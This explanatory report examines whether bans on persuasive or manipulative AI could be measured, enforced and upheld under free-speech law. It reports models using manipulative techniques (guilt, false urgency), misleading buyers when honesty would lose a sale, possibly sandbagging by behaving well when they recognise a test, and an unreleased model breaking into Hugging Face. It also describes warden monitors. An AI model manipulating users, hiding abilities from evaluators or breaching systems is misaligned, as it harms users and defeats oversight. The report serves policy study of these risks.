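The study reports these results as odds ratios. After explicit steering in finance, 327 people switched and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87 to 1. In the control group, the odds were 0.54 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The odds ratio for explicit steering was 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health.

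Gemini also affected what people did with their money in the finance experiments, where 62% staked some of their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% of the control group. In the policy experiments, about 15% gave up some of their bonus for a campaign group, compared with 12% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A regulator who tested Gemini only on health might have concluded that it was hardly more persuasive than a leaflet. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews by other people, so the model's score depended partly on how persuasive the cards were.

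### Manipulating more often did not reliably work better

To measure propensity, the researchers used a language model to flag eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when Gemini had not been instructed to manipulate.

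In the policy experiments, explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies but was not significantly more effective on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour. It worked better in the health experiments, where 55% switched sides rather than 41%. But the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so they cannot say whether manipulation explains the difference in health.

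People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

Counting the manipulative techniques a model uses and measuring how much it changes people's minds therefore can't replace each other. Counting techniques suits a ban on manipulative practices, because it shows how the model behaves. For a ban on persuasive capability, measuring changes of mind is more suitable because it shows what the model can achieve.

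The count also depends on which language model does it. The model matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. On the hard cases, experts also agreed little with the model, and even less with ordinary raters. A company facing a €35 million fine would contest the borderline cases, and a court might struggle to decide who was right.

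### How many people a test needs

Opinions vary so much from person to person that a small test can easily miss a real effect. Imagine a regulator who wants to know whether an AI system is more persuasive than human experts, with one group of participants talking to the system and another to the experts. The calculation below assumes that:

- ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that most people fall within 25 points of the average
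- the regulator accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists
- the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist, which statisticians call 80% power

The number of people needed in each group is then:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ gap² = 9,800 ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a gap of 1 point, the regulator needs about 9,800 people per group. To detect a gap of 4 points, roughly AI's lead over the coached debaters, it needs 9,800 ÷ 4², or about 610.

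These numbers are illustrative, and a well-designed test would need fewer people. Researchers can ask for everyone's opinion beforehand and adjust for it, because a person's first rating predicts much of the second. If the correlation between the two ratings is 0.8, the test needs 64% fewer people, or about 220 per group for the 4-point gap and 3,500 per group for the 1-point gap. Each test covers only one subject in one country, so testing three subjects in three countries, as Google DeepMind did, would take about 4,000 people for the 4-point gap and over 63,000 for the 1-point gap.

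Adding participants does not make up for a shortage of human experts. If only 20 canvassers take part, thousands of extra conversations will show more precisely how persuasive those 20 are, but not whether they are typical of canvassers.

The conventional 80% power is also rather low for a safety test, since the test would miss one in five systems with a true lead of 4 points. Worse, a company could pass by testing too few people to detect a lead. The law could prevent this by making the company show that its system is below the limit, instead of making the regulator show that it is above.

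Suppose the limit is 12 points and a company measures an effect of 10. With 220 people per group and the same adjustment for earlier opinions, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. The true effect could therefore be as high as 12.8, so the company has not shown that its system is legal. With 3,500 people per group, the margin is about 0.7 points and the system passes.

### Cheaper tests without people

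Repeating an experiment with thousands of people for every model update is slow and expensive. Developers can instead use automated benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of requests and score its replies.

One benchmark tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. The rate has since fallen close to zero with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

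This benchmark measures whether a model will try to persuade people when asked, rather than how well it does so. A model that refuses to promote terrorism may still be extremely good at changing people's minds about taxes, and one that agrees to every request may convince nobody. The benchmark is therefore useful for checking a developer's safeguards, but it cannot show whether a model exceeds a limit on persuasive ability.

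Another cheap method is to have a language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues simulated participants who varied in how much they knew about the subject and how easily they were convinced. In these conversations, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than double those with real people, but explicit steering produced far more manipulation with simulated and real users alike. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but not for checking whether a model meets a fixed legal limit.

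Simulations let researchers instruct a model to be as vicious as possible toward a user, which would be unethical with a real person. But researchers cannot learn from these simulations how often real people would give in.

A model's score on one automated test may also not predict its score on another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six tasks. In one task, a model had to sell a product and answer a scripted buyer's five questions about it, and the researchers counted misleading or false answers. In another, a model argued for a false claim before three jurors.

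For each of the first five tasks, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of tasks and was negative for four of them. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

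With only six models, rankings can differ widely by chance. Some of the tasks also test manipulation only in a loose sense. One scored models on how little they contributed to a shared fund, and another on how generously they privately rated a favoured candidate before any discussion. It isn't surprising that such different behaviours aren't correlated. Still, the result is a good reason not to certify a model based on one benchmark.

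The tasks also showed that a test can easily make a model look better than it is. In the sales task, the quality of the product affected the models' honesty more than the instructions or the reward for selling did. Models misled buyers more when an honest answer would have lost the sale, so a test with only good products would have made them all look more honest.

### How a dangerous model could pass

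Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions. For example, a tester whose only instruction to GPT-5 was to rely on information would have missed nearly half of the persuasive effect that Chen and colleagues found. It would be better to try many instructions and judge the model by its best result. The best instruction may have succeeded partly by luck, so the tester should then try it again on new participants.

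A model may also become more persuasive if someone trains it to persuade after the test. With a limit of 8 points, for example, the small Llama model in the Science study would have passed before its post-training and failed afterwards. Testers can guard against this by training a copy to persuade and testing that too. This matters most when outsiders can modify the model after release. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety policy that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities.

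A model might also recognise a test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. The Future Society reports that Athens participants thought advanced systems already behave differently when they know they are being observed. A persuasion experiment may be easy to recognise, because few ordinary users rate a policy from 0 to 100 and then argue about it for exactly six exchanges. Tests of propensity are probably more vulnerable than tests of ability, because a model can hide its propensity just by behaving well while it is observed, but to hide its ability it must argue badly on purpose when told to persuade. Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use, or compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

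Test participants may differ from the people who will use the product. Akbulut and colleagues recruited theirs from online platforms for paid tasks. They also found differences between countries that a company testing only in Britain would have missed. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to act on the model's advice, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of their bonus, even though fewer of them became more confident in a view they already held.

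An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot has no effect on 99 people and shifts the hundredth person's views by 60 points, its average effect is 0.6 points, which would pass any plausible limit. The hundredth person might be a lonely teenager, but researchers are most reluctant to recruit children and people in crisis.

This reluctance is part of a larger difficulty. An ethical experiment cannot cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. No review board would let a chatbot try to talk cancer patients out of chemotherapy. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore used invented supplements and small bonuses, and at the end they made participants watch an explanation and pass a quiz about it. If a model can sell a fake sleeping pill in a study, a regulator still has to guess how far it could push someone whose health or savings are at stake.

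The study also left out companionship and romance, as well as speech and video. King says the company plans to study audio, video and images, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs. Those tests may reveal more about companion chatbots than another experiment on investment funds would.

### What developers have promised to test

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that list the abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The current version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026.

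A model reaches the company's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

The policy gives no number for "substantially", so even an outsider with all the results from the Gemini study could not tell whether Gemini had reached the policy's threshold. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. A policy this vague is also poorly suited to the approach some Athens participants wanted, in which regulators focus on checking whether companies follow their own policies.

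The company could still release a model that crossed the threshold if safeguards reduced the risk to a level it considered acceptable. It may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for any one release, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

Google DeepMind runs its full assessment before first releasing a new leading model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if it thinks that version is meaningfully more capable, judging partly by size and general benchmarks. Size and general benchmarks are poor guides to persuasiveness, as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o showed.

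In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas that qualify: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

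OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of covert influence campaigns. These measures resemble a practice ban. They may well stop a campaign from misusing ChatGPT, but they do not require OpenAI to find out how persuasive its next model is.

Persuasion probably fits the last of OpenAI's criteria worst, because its effects are gradual and often fade. Supporters of a ban would dispute that these effects can always be remedied. It would now be harder to exclude persuasion as unmeasurable, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of conversations.

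Observers disagreed about the decision. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks to research, and noted that similar policies at other companies also left it out. Google DeepMind added it to its policy five months later. xAI was also testing for it by April 2026, according to the company's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

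OpenAI may yet change its mind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, and developers could make the same mistake about persuasion. The company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a new model had reached the critical level for hacking.

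### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for makers of the most advanced models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has committed to assessing a risk that its own framework leaves out.

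The Code also addresses some ways a dangerous model could pass its tests. Under the Code, companies should bring out a model's full abilities in testing and reduce the chance that it deceives the testers. But the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes, which a company can only predict, not measure, before release. A company could therefore find that its model manipulates people in 9% of its replies and still report that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could challenge that judgement, but it would have no agreed limit to hold the company to.

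## Whether a prohibition could be enforced

Even with a clear definition and a sound test, a regulator still has to find violators, few of whom will submit their systems for testing. It could look for them when they buy the computing power for a large model, train it, release it, give people access to it, or use it on somebody. The early stages involve few companies, so they are easier to monitor than the later ones, which are closer to the harm but involve millions of private conversations.

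### Computing power

Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to do in secret. A law could therefore cover every model whose training used more than a certain number of calculations. Such a threshold fits persuasion badly, as the Science study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues shows. The small open-weight Llama model in the table was post-trained to select the most persuasive of several draft replies.

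| Model | Calculations in main training (trillion trillions, estimated) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the best reply selected | 0.75 | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 38 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 38 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 210 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 464 | 9.1 |

The Llama result comes from a separate experiment, so small differences mean little. But a threshold of 10 trillion trillion calculations would cover the four large models and miss the small Llama, which was about as persuasive as two of them. It would also treat the two versions of GPT-4o alike. A threshold low enough to cover the small Llama would cover all but five of the models in the study. Among models post-trained by their developers, those trained with more computing were not reliably more persuasive.

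The small model did have help from a large one. A version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through a service OpenAI sells, chose its replies. A regulator could require companies that sell such services to refuse customers who are building persuasion systems. That would not stop someone who used an open-weight model to choose the replies, though the study did not test whether an open-weight model would work as well.

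### Training

A law could instead forbid training a model specifically to persuade. Lawmakers would struggle to specify which techniques to forbid, because studies disagree about which ones work. In the Science study, selecting replies made open-weight models more persuasive, but training them to imitate persuasive conversations did not.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Some of the texts came from a small open-weight model at successive stages of training. Training the model on examples of persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73% over the previous stage. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, did not increase it significantly. That stage reused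 the same arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Participants read fixed texts and gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the result may not hold for conversations.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a third method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded when one succeeds. This model was even smaller, with 3 billion parameters, and was rewarded for moving another language model towards a chosen position. After training, it persuaded about as well as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained with. All of these listeners were models, so the study does not show that the method works on people. If it does, a developer could train a persuasive model without recruiting human participants, which would leave less evidence for a regulator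 to find.

Cheng and You based their training on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader gains an advantage by choosing which information to reveal. Suppose 30% of a dealer's used phones are sound, and customers buy a phone only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the dealer tests every phone thoroughly and publishes the results, he sells 30% of them. If he reveals nothing, he sells none. But if he uses a lenient test that passes every sound phone and three in seven of the faulty ones, 60% of the phones pass. Half of those are sound, so customers buy them all, even if they know exactly how lenient the test is. A rule requiring accuracy would not catch the dealer, because he has told no lies.

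Since no single technique accounts for a model's persuasiveness, the law would have to forbid any training meant to increase it. A regulator could enforce this at a large company by reading its training records and questioning its engineers. But the rule would also forbid a health service from training a chatbot to help smokers quit. It could also miss the largest gains, because OpenAI's post-training, which may not have aimed at persuasion, increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness more than the study's persuasion training increased that of the open-weight models.

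A regulator might have more success restricting the data used to train persuasive models. To learn what persuades people, a developer needs records of conversations and of how far each changed someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because the rest could help someone train a persuasive model. Withholding transcripts makes it harder for other scientists to check the work, and it does little to stop a company that can collect its own data through a popular chatbot.

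Skladany, writing in the magazine Noema in November 2025, proposed keeping data about human weaknesses out of training. This is most practical for records about individuals, such as a list of customers who buy things when they are upset. It is less practical for general knowledge, because a model that had never read about addiction, grief or cognitive biases would be a poor source of help for people who suffer from them, and it could not warn a pensioner that a caller was using a familiar trick. Such a model might still be very persuasive about a congestion charge, because it could argue from facts about traffic without knowing anyone's weaknesses.

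### Release and access

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. A ban on release would therefore apply only to future models and leave existing ones in circulation, including many that run on a laptop. If almost any small model can become a good persuader with some extra work, a strict ban would also end open-weight releases altogether. Hospitals that run such models on their own computers to keep patients' records private would lose access to new ones.

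Rules on access are more flexible. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check who its customers are, so it could offer a persuasive system to a stop-smoking clinic and refuse it to an anonymous buyer. These rules do not affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

However, that person still needs an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging services and other platforms use identity checks, which may become stricter as AI improves. Without accounts or phone numbers, a propagandist can't reach people on these platforms, however persuasive the model. These checks therefore work against open-weight persuaders as well as commercial ones, which no rule about models does. But they also make it harder to stay anonymous, and a dissident or a woman hiding from a violent husband may need anonymity more than most people need protection from chatbots.

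### Limits on speed, length and personal data

Making AI write at human speed and length removed its lead over the coached debaters, so a government might impose the same limits on chatbots. Delays are easy to enforce, because a chatbot company's software can wait before sending a reply. Length limits are harder to enforce. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models how many words to write, the models' replies matched the requested length only loosely, and some models regularly wrote too much.

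The researchers dealt with this by adjusting the target every day so that the average came out right. For example, if the goal is 51 words and the models have averaged 61 by the halfway point, the target for the second half is 41. A company could similarly satisfy a legal limit on average length by balancing long, persuasive replies with very short ones. The law would need to limit the length of each message instead. It would also need to limit the number of messages per minute, or the company could split a long argument into ten messages.

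Such limits would make chatbots much less useful to someone who wants a contract explained before a meeting. Exempting conversations that aren't persuasive would require someone to decide which ones are. A more sensible rule would limit only systems that an organisation uses to persuade people, such as a campaign's chatbot for contacting voters. This rule would not affect help with homework or contracts, but it would miss a general assistant with a hidden slant.

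Limits on personal data would offer little protection in a single conversation about policy, where personalisation adds little to persuasion, but they might matter more for companion chatbots. They would also stop an assistant from remembering useful facts, such as its user's nut allergy. Lawmakers could let a chatbot remember such facts but not use them to persuade, though a regulator would find it hard to tell which memories had shaped a reply.

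### A second AI that warns the user

A government could help the listener instead of weakening the persuader. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user about manipulation. The warden cannot block or change what the first model writes.

With an AI's help, each of the 120 participants made four decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire or which of three funds to invest in. For two of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal that worked against the participant. In the investment task, for example, it promoted a fund that paid the broker a high fee. Only some participants had a warden.

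Without a warden, people made the decision the AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time, though some might have done so anyway. With a warden, they did so 30.4% of the time. The reduction was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, where the 19-point drop could be due to chance.

The warnings also made people distrust good advice. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the decision it rightly recommended. In the hiring task, the warden often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's fear of the worst case and treated sound advice about average returns as suspicious.

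This problem would probably be worse in politics. Most of the participants' decisions had a better and a worse answer, so a warden could notice when the AI pushed the worse one. Whether to introduce a basic income has no such answer. A warden that became suspicious whenever someone argued well would also discourage people from listening to good arguments.

A warden also has to read everything its user writes, and it gains influence of its own, since participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. If the company that makes the chatbot also supplies the warden, it could choose what to warn people about. A small warden that runs on the user's own phone would avoid much of this and may protect them well enough. In simulations with AI playing the user, manipulative models succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user, and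 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. So small open-weight models, which make a ban so hard to enforce, could also make protection cheap. A law could help by requiring large chatbot companies to let users connect a warden of their choice.

### Looking for manipulation in private conversations

Rules about use target the harm most directly, but enforcing them depends on someone noticing it. A shopper misled by a chatbot may never complain, because successful manipulation leaves her satisfied. The only other party that might see the conversation is the company that profited from it.

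A government could order companies to scan every conversation for manipulation. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in a week, and 10,000 of them are seriously manipulative. A very good scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

- Manipulative conversations flagged: 90% × 10,000 = 9,000
- Innocent conversations flagged: 1% × 99,990,000 = 999,900

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be manipulative. To find them, officials or company staff would have to read roughly a million private conversations a week, many of them about illness, debt or marriage. People who knew this might stop asking chatbots about these subjects.

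European governments have hesitated to require scanning even for much worse material. In 2025, a compromise text from the Council of the European Union, where member governments negotiate laws, removed detection orders from a proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material and kept only a request that the Commission consider within three years whether mandatory detection might be possible in future. Child abuse images are far easier to define than manipulation, so a general order to search conversations for manipulation seems unlikely and unwise.

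A regulator can investigate without monitoring users' private messages. It can open test accounts, inspect the instructions a company gives its chatbot, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and invite users to submit conversations that worry them. These methods work well against a company that manipulates many people in the same way, but they are poor at catching one that tailors its manipulation to a few people, because a test account may never receive the same treatment.

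### Foreign operations and companies that leave

A foreign intelligence service will ignore another country's ban. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers, out of the regulator's reach. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, notes that chatbots can change voters' minds at low cost, in any language and at any hour.

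A ban might still make such operations somewhat less effective by denying them the best commercial systems. Otherwise, the defence has to come from the platforms, which can find and remove networks of false accounts whatever software writes the messages. A ban might weaken the overall defence if it stopped a health ministry from using a persuasive system to answer a foreign rumour about vaccines.

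Legitimate companies can also avoid a ban by leaving the country. If a country accounted for 1% of an AI company's worldwide turnover and adopted fines as large as the EU's, up to 7% of that turnover, a single maximum fine would equal seven years of the company's sales there. If the company is unsure whether its next model will stay within the limit, it may prefer to withdraw. Some of its customers would then use the product through a foreign connection or switch to an open-weight model, and the regulator would have less control over what they use. A large market such as the EU has more bargaining power, and several small countries could gain some by adopting the same limit and test.

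### What the ban on nudification apps can teach

The EU's new ban on nudification apps, which make intimate images of people without their consent, also deals with a use of AI that is easy to hide. It covers child sexual abuse material too (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). At first sight this looks like a capability ban. When the EU's institutions reached a provisional deal in May, Euronews (2026) reported that developers of large models would be directly responsible if people used their systems to make such images.

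The final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is more careful. It states that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company may not offer a system in two cases:

- The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

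Such measures include removing certain images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material.

Open-weight developers worried about being blamed for how others used their models. While the EU was still negotiating the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers who took appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse a model or get round its safeguards. The final text partly addresses this concern. When someone evades the safeguards, the company must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, including as open source.

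This approach works because the forbidden output is visible. An official can request a picture, save it and show it to a judge. The company can filter out such pictures before users see them, and victims and bystanders can recognise them. After the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, users made sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them directly on the social network X. Investigations under two EU laws began almost immediately, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

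Superhuman persuasion cannot be identified from a single output. A reply from a system that beats every human debater may look like a reply from one that doesn't, since the difference appears only in an experiment with hundreds of people. A filter therefore cannot remove it. Even manipulation can depend on what is left out. "This fund has performed well for ten years" is good information from an adviser who also mentions the fee, but part of a deception if the adviser hides it.

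Bans on AI-generated intimate images made without consent can also be hard to enforce. A picture does not show whether the person in it agreed, so the EU expects apps that make intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and proving consent. The Grok images came to light because people posted them, but someone who makes such a picture on his own computer and never shares it is as hard to catch as a chatbot that manipulates a user in private.

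A law on manipulation could still borrow the EU's second case by requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against specific kinds of manipulation that a regulator can reproduce, such as a chatbot agreeing to frighten a debtor into taking out a loan. The regulator would need only the chatbot's reply as evidence, not an experiment on thousands of people. This would improve a practice ban but not a capability ban, because a system can refuse every such request and still be extremely persuasive.

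### The companies that reach most people

Supporters of a ban can accept nearly all these difficulties and still think it worthwhile. Laws against fraud stop most banks from committing it, even though some fraudsters still break them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general chatbots each week, and a few companies run the most popular ones. Those companies are much easier to regulate than an individual with a laptop because they have offices, bank accounts, employees who might report them and records that a court can demand.

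The largest companies may matter more than smaller developers, because the number of people a system reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and the owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. A law that bound only the largest companies could therefore cover most conversations people have with AI, even if it missed most of the systems capable of persuading them.

If that is the best reason to accept an imperfect ban, the law should apply to companies based on how many people use their chatbots, rather than how much computing went into training them. It should also focus on what companies can do with that reach, such as giving millions of users advice with the same hidden slant. A regulator can look for this using test accounts and company records, without deciding how persuasive a system is allowed to be. But a user threshold would not protect the few officials deciding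 on a merger, because a company could persuade them with a small model of its own, without a mass audience.

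## Whether a ban would survive free-speech law

A court could strike down a ban even if the government had solved every problem of definition, testing and enforcement. In the United States, the obstacle is the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. American judges first decide what kind of law they are reviewing, which often settles the case. They seldom weigh a law's benefits directly against its harm to speech.

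A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject or message. It normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling aim by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass, and a law that takes one side in a debate almost never does. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on concert volume, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't restrict speech at all, such as a safety standard for toasters, needs only a rational basis, and almost any sensible reason is enough.

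Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, thinks the same distinctions matter for AI. Even though a chatbot isn't human, restricting it can raise serious constitutional problems if the restriction affects people who speak, write, listen or read. A court would therefore have to ask whose speech a ban on persuasive AI restricts, and then whether the ban restricts that speech because of its effect on people's minds.

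### Whose speech it is

The company that makes a chatbot might claim the chatbot's words as its own speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare an AI company, which chooses training data and uses human feedback to shape the answers, to a newspaper's owner, who hires reporters and sets policies. They admit that the comparison may go too far, since nobody at the company has seen most of what the model writes.

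Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that what a chatbot says is not its developer's speech. OpenAI does not build ChatGPT to express any particular message, and its staff would disagree with many of the opinions it can produce. Salib compares this to parents, who don't speak through their children even though they raised them. He adds that a corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so if none of them is speaking through the chatbot, the corporation isn't either.

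Salib's argument is convincing for a general assistant that answers whatever people ask. It is weaker for a company that instructs its chatbot to argue against a congestion charge, because the company is then spreading its own message, as a campaign does when it hires canvassers. So a developer may have its best free-speech claim when it deliberately slants its chatbot's answers, which is one of the things supporters of a ban fear most.

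Users can also claim to be speaking. A retired pharmacist who asks an AI system to help her write about a dangerous drug is expressing her own view. Volokh and his co-authors compare such a system to a camera, since several appeals courts have held that people may record the police in public, partly because the recording helps them speak later. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive AI-made election videos, after a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement sued. Salib agrees that AI can be a tool for speech, but thinks rules on tools should face only intermediate scrutiny.

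The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a harder example. A man tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system decides whom to target, then writes and posts thousands of attacks. A state then bans autonomous AI electioneering. The man supplied the goal but wrote none of the posts, so it is much harder to call them his speech than to call the letter the pharmacist's speech.

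### The right to listen

Volokh and colleagues think listeners have the strongest free-speech claim. An American has a constitutional right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle is dead and has no constitutional rights himself. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot can "really" speak, because people can learn from its answers.

The best precedent for opponents of a ban is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had ordered the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. When a copy of the *Peking Review* arrived for Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, he sued instead of returning the reply card. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it violated the addressee's rights. In a concurring opinion, Justice Brennan noted that the senders' rights were not before the Court, and reasoned that spreading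 ideas achieves nothing if willing readers can't receive them.

The law in *Lamont* also resembled a ban on persuasive AI because it partly defined the mail it restricted by its power to change minds. Its definition of propaganda included material likely to "prevail upon, indoctrinate, convert, induce, or in any other way influence" Americans about foreign governments and their policies. The Court did not rule on that definition. It relied on the narrower ground that people had to ask officials in writing for their mail, which might frighten a schoolteacher, for example, into doing without it.

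Salib therefore reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. He prefers *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country. Mandel had no First Amendment rights abroad, so only the professors' interest in hearing him was at stake, and the Court required little more from the government than a legitimate reason. If chatbots likewise have no First Amendment rights, Congress could restrict what they tell Americans under a similarly lenient standard.

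Sunstein replies that *Kleindienst* was about immigration, where the government has unusually wide powers. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser already living in the United States. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

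Even so, cases about borders and prisons are poor models for a chatbot on someone's own phone. The government kept Mandel out but left Americans free to buy his books, whereas a release ban would withhold the words themselves. *Lamont* is closer to a release ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* interprets it as the first case to protect listeners independently of any right of the speaker. That interpretation fits Brennan's concurrence better than Salib's does.

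Other scholars deny that chatbot output is speech. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that no human knows what a model will say when it generates its output, while David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models have no intention to communicate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly objects that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. But unlike the crash, a chatbot's explanation of a tax bill can be true, false or persuasive. Someone who reads the explanation before voting has much the same interest in it whether a person or a model wrote it.

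### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.

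Conway let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but declined to decide whether those rights covered the chatbot's output, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. Commentators often describe the ruling as a defeat for AI speech. Contrary to the university site's account, Stanger and Schneier (2026) write in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that Conway did not accept the company's argument about its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

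*Garcia* is weak authority for either side because it is one trial judge's early ruling and binds no other court. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case has since reportedly settled along with similar suits (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*), so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

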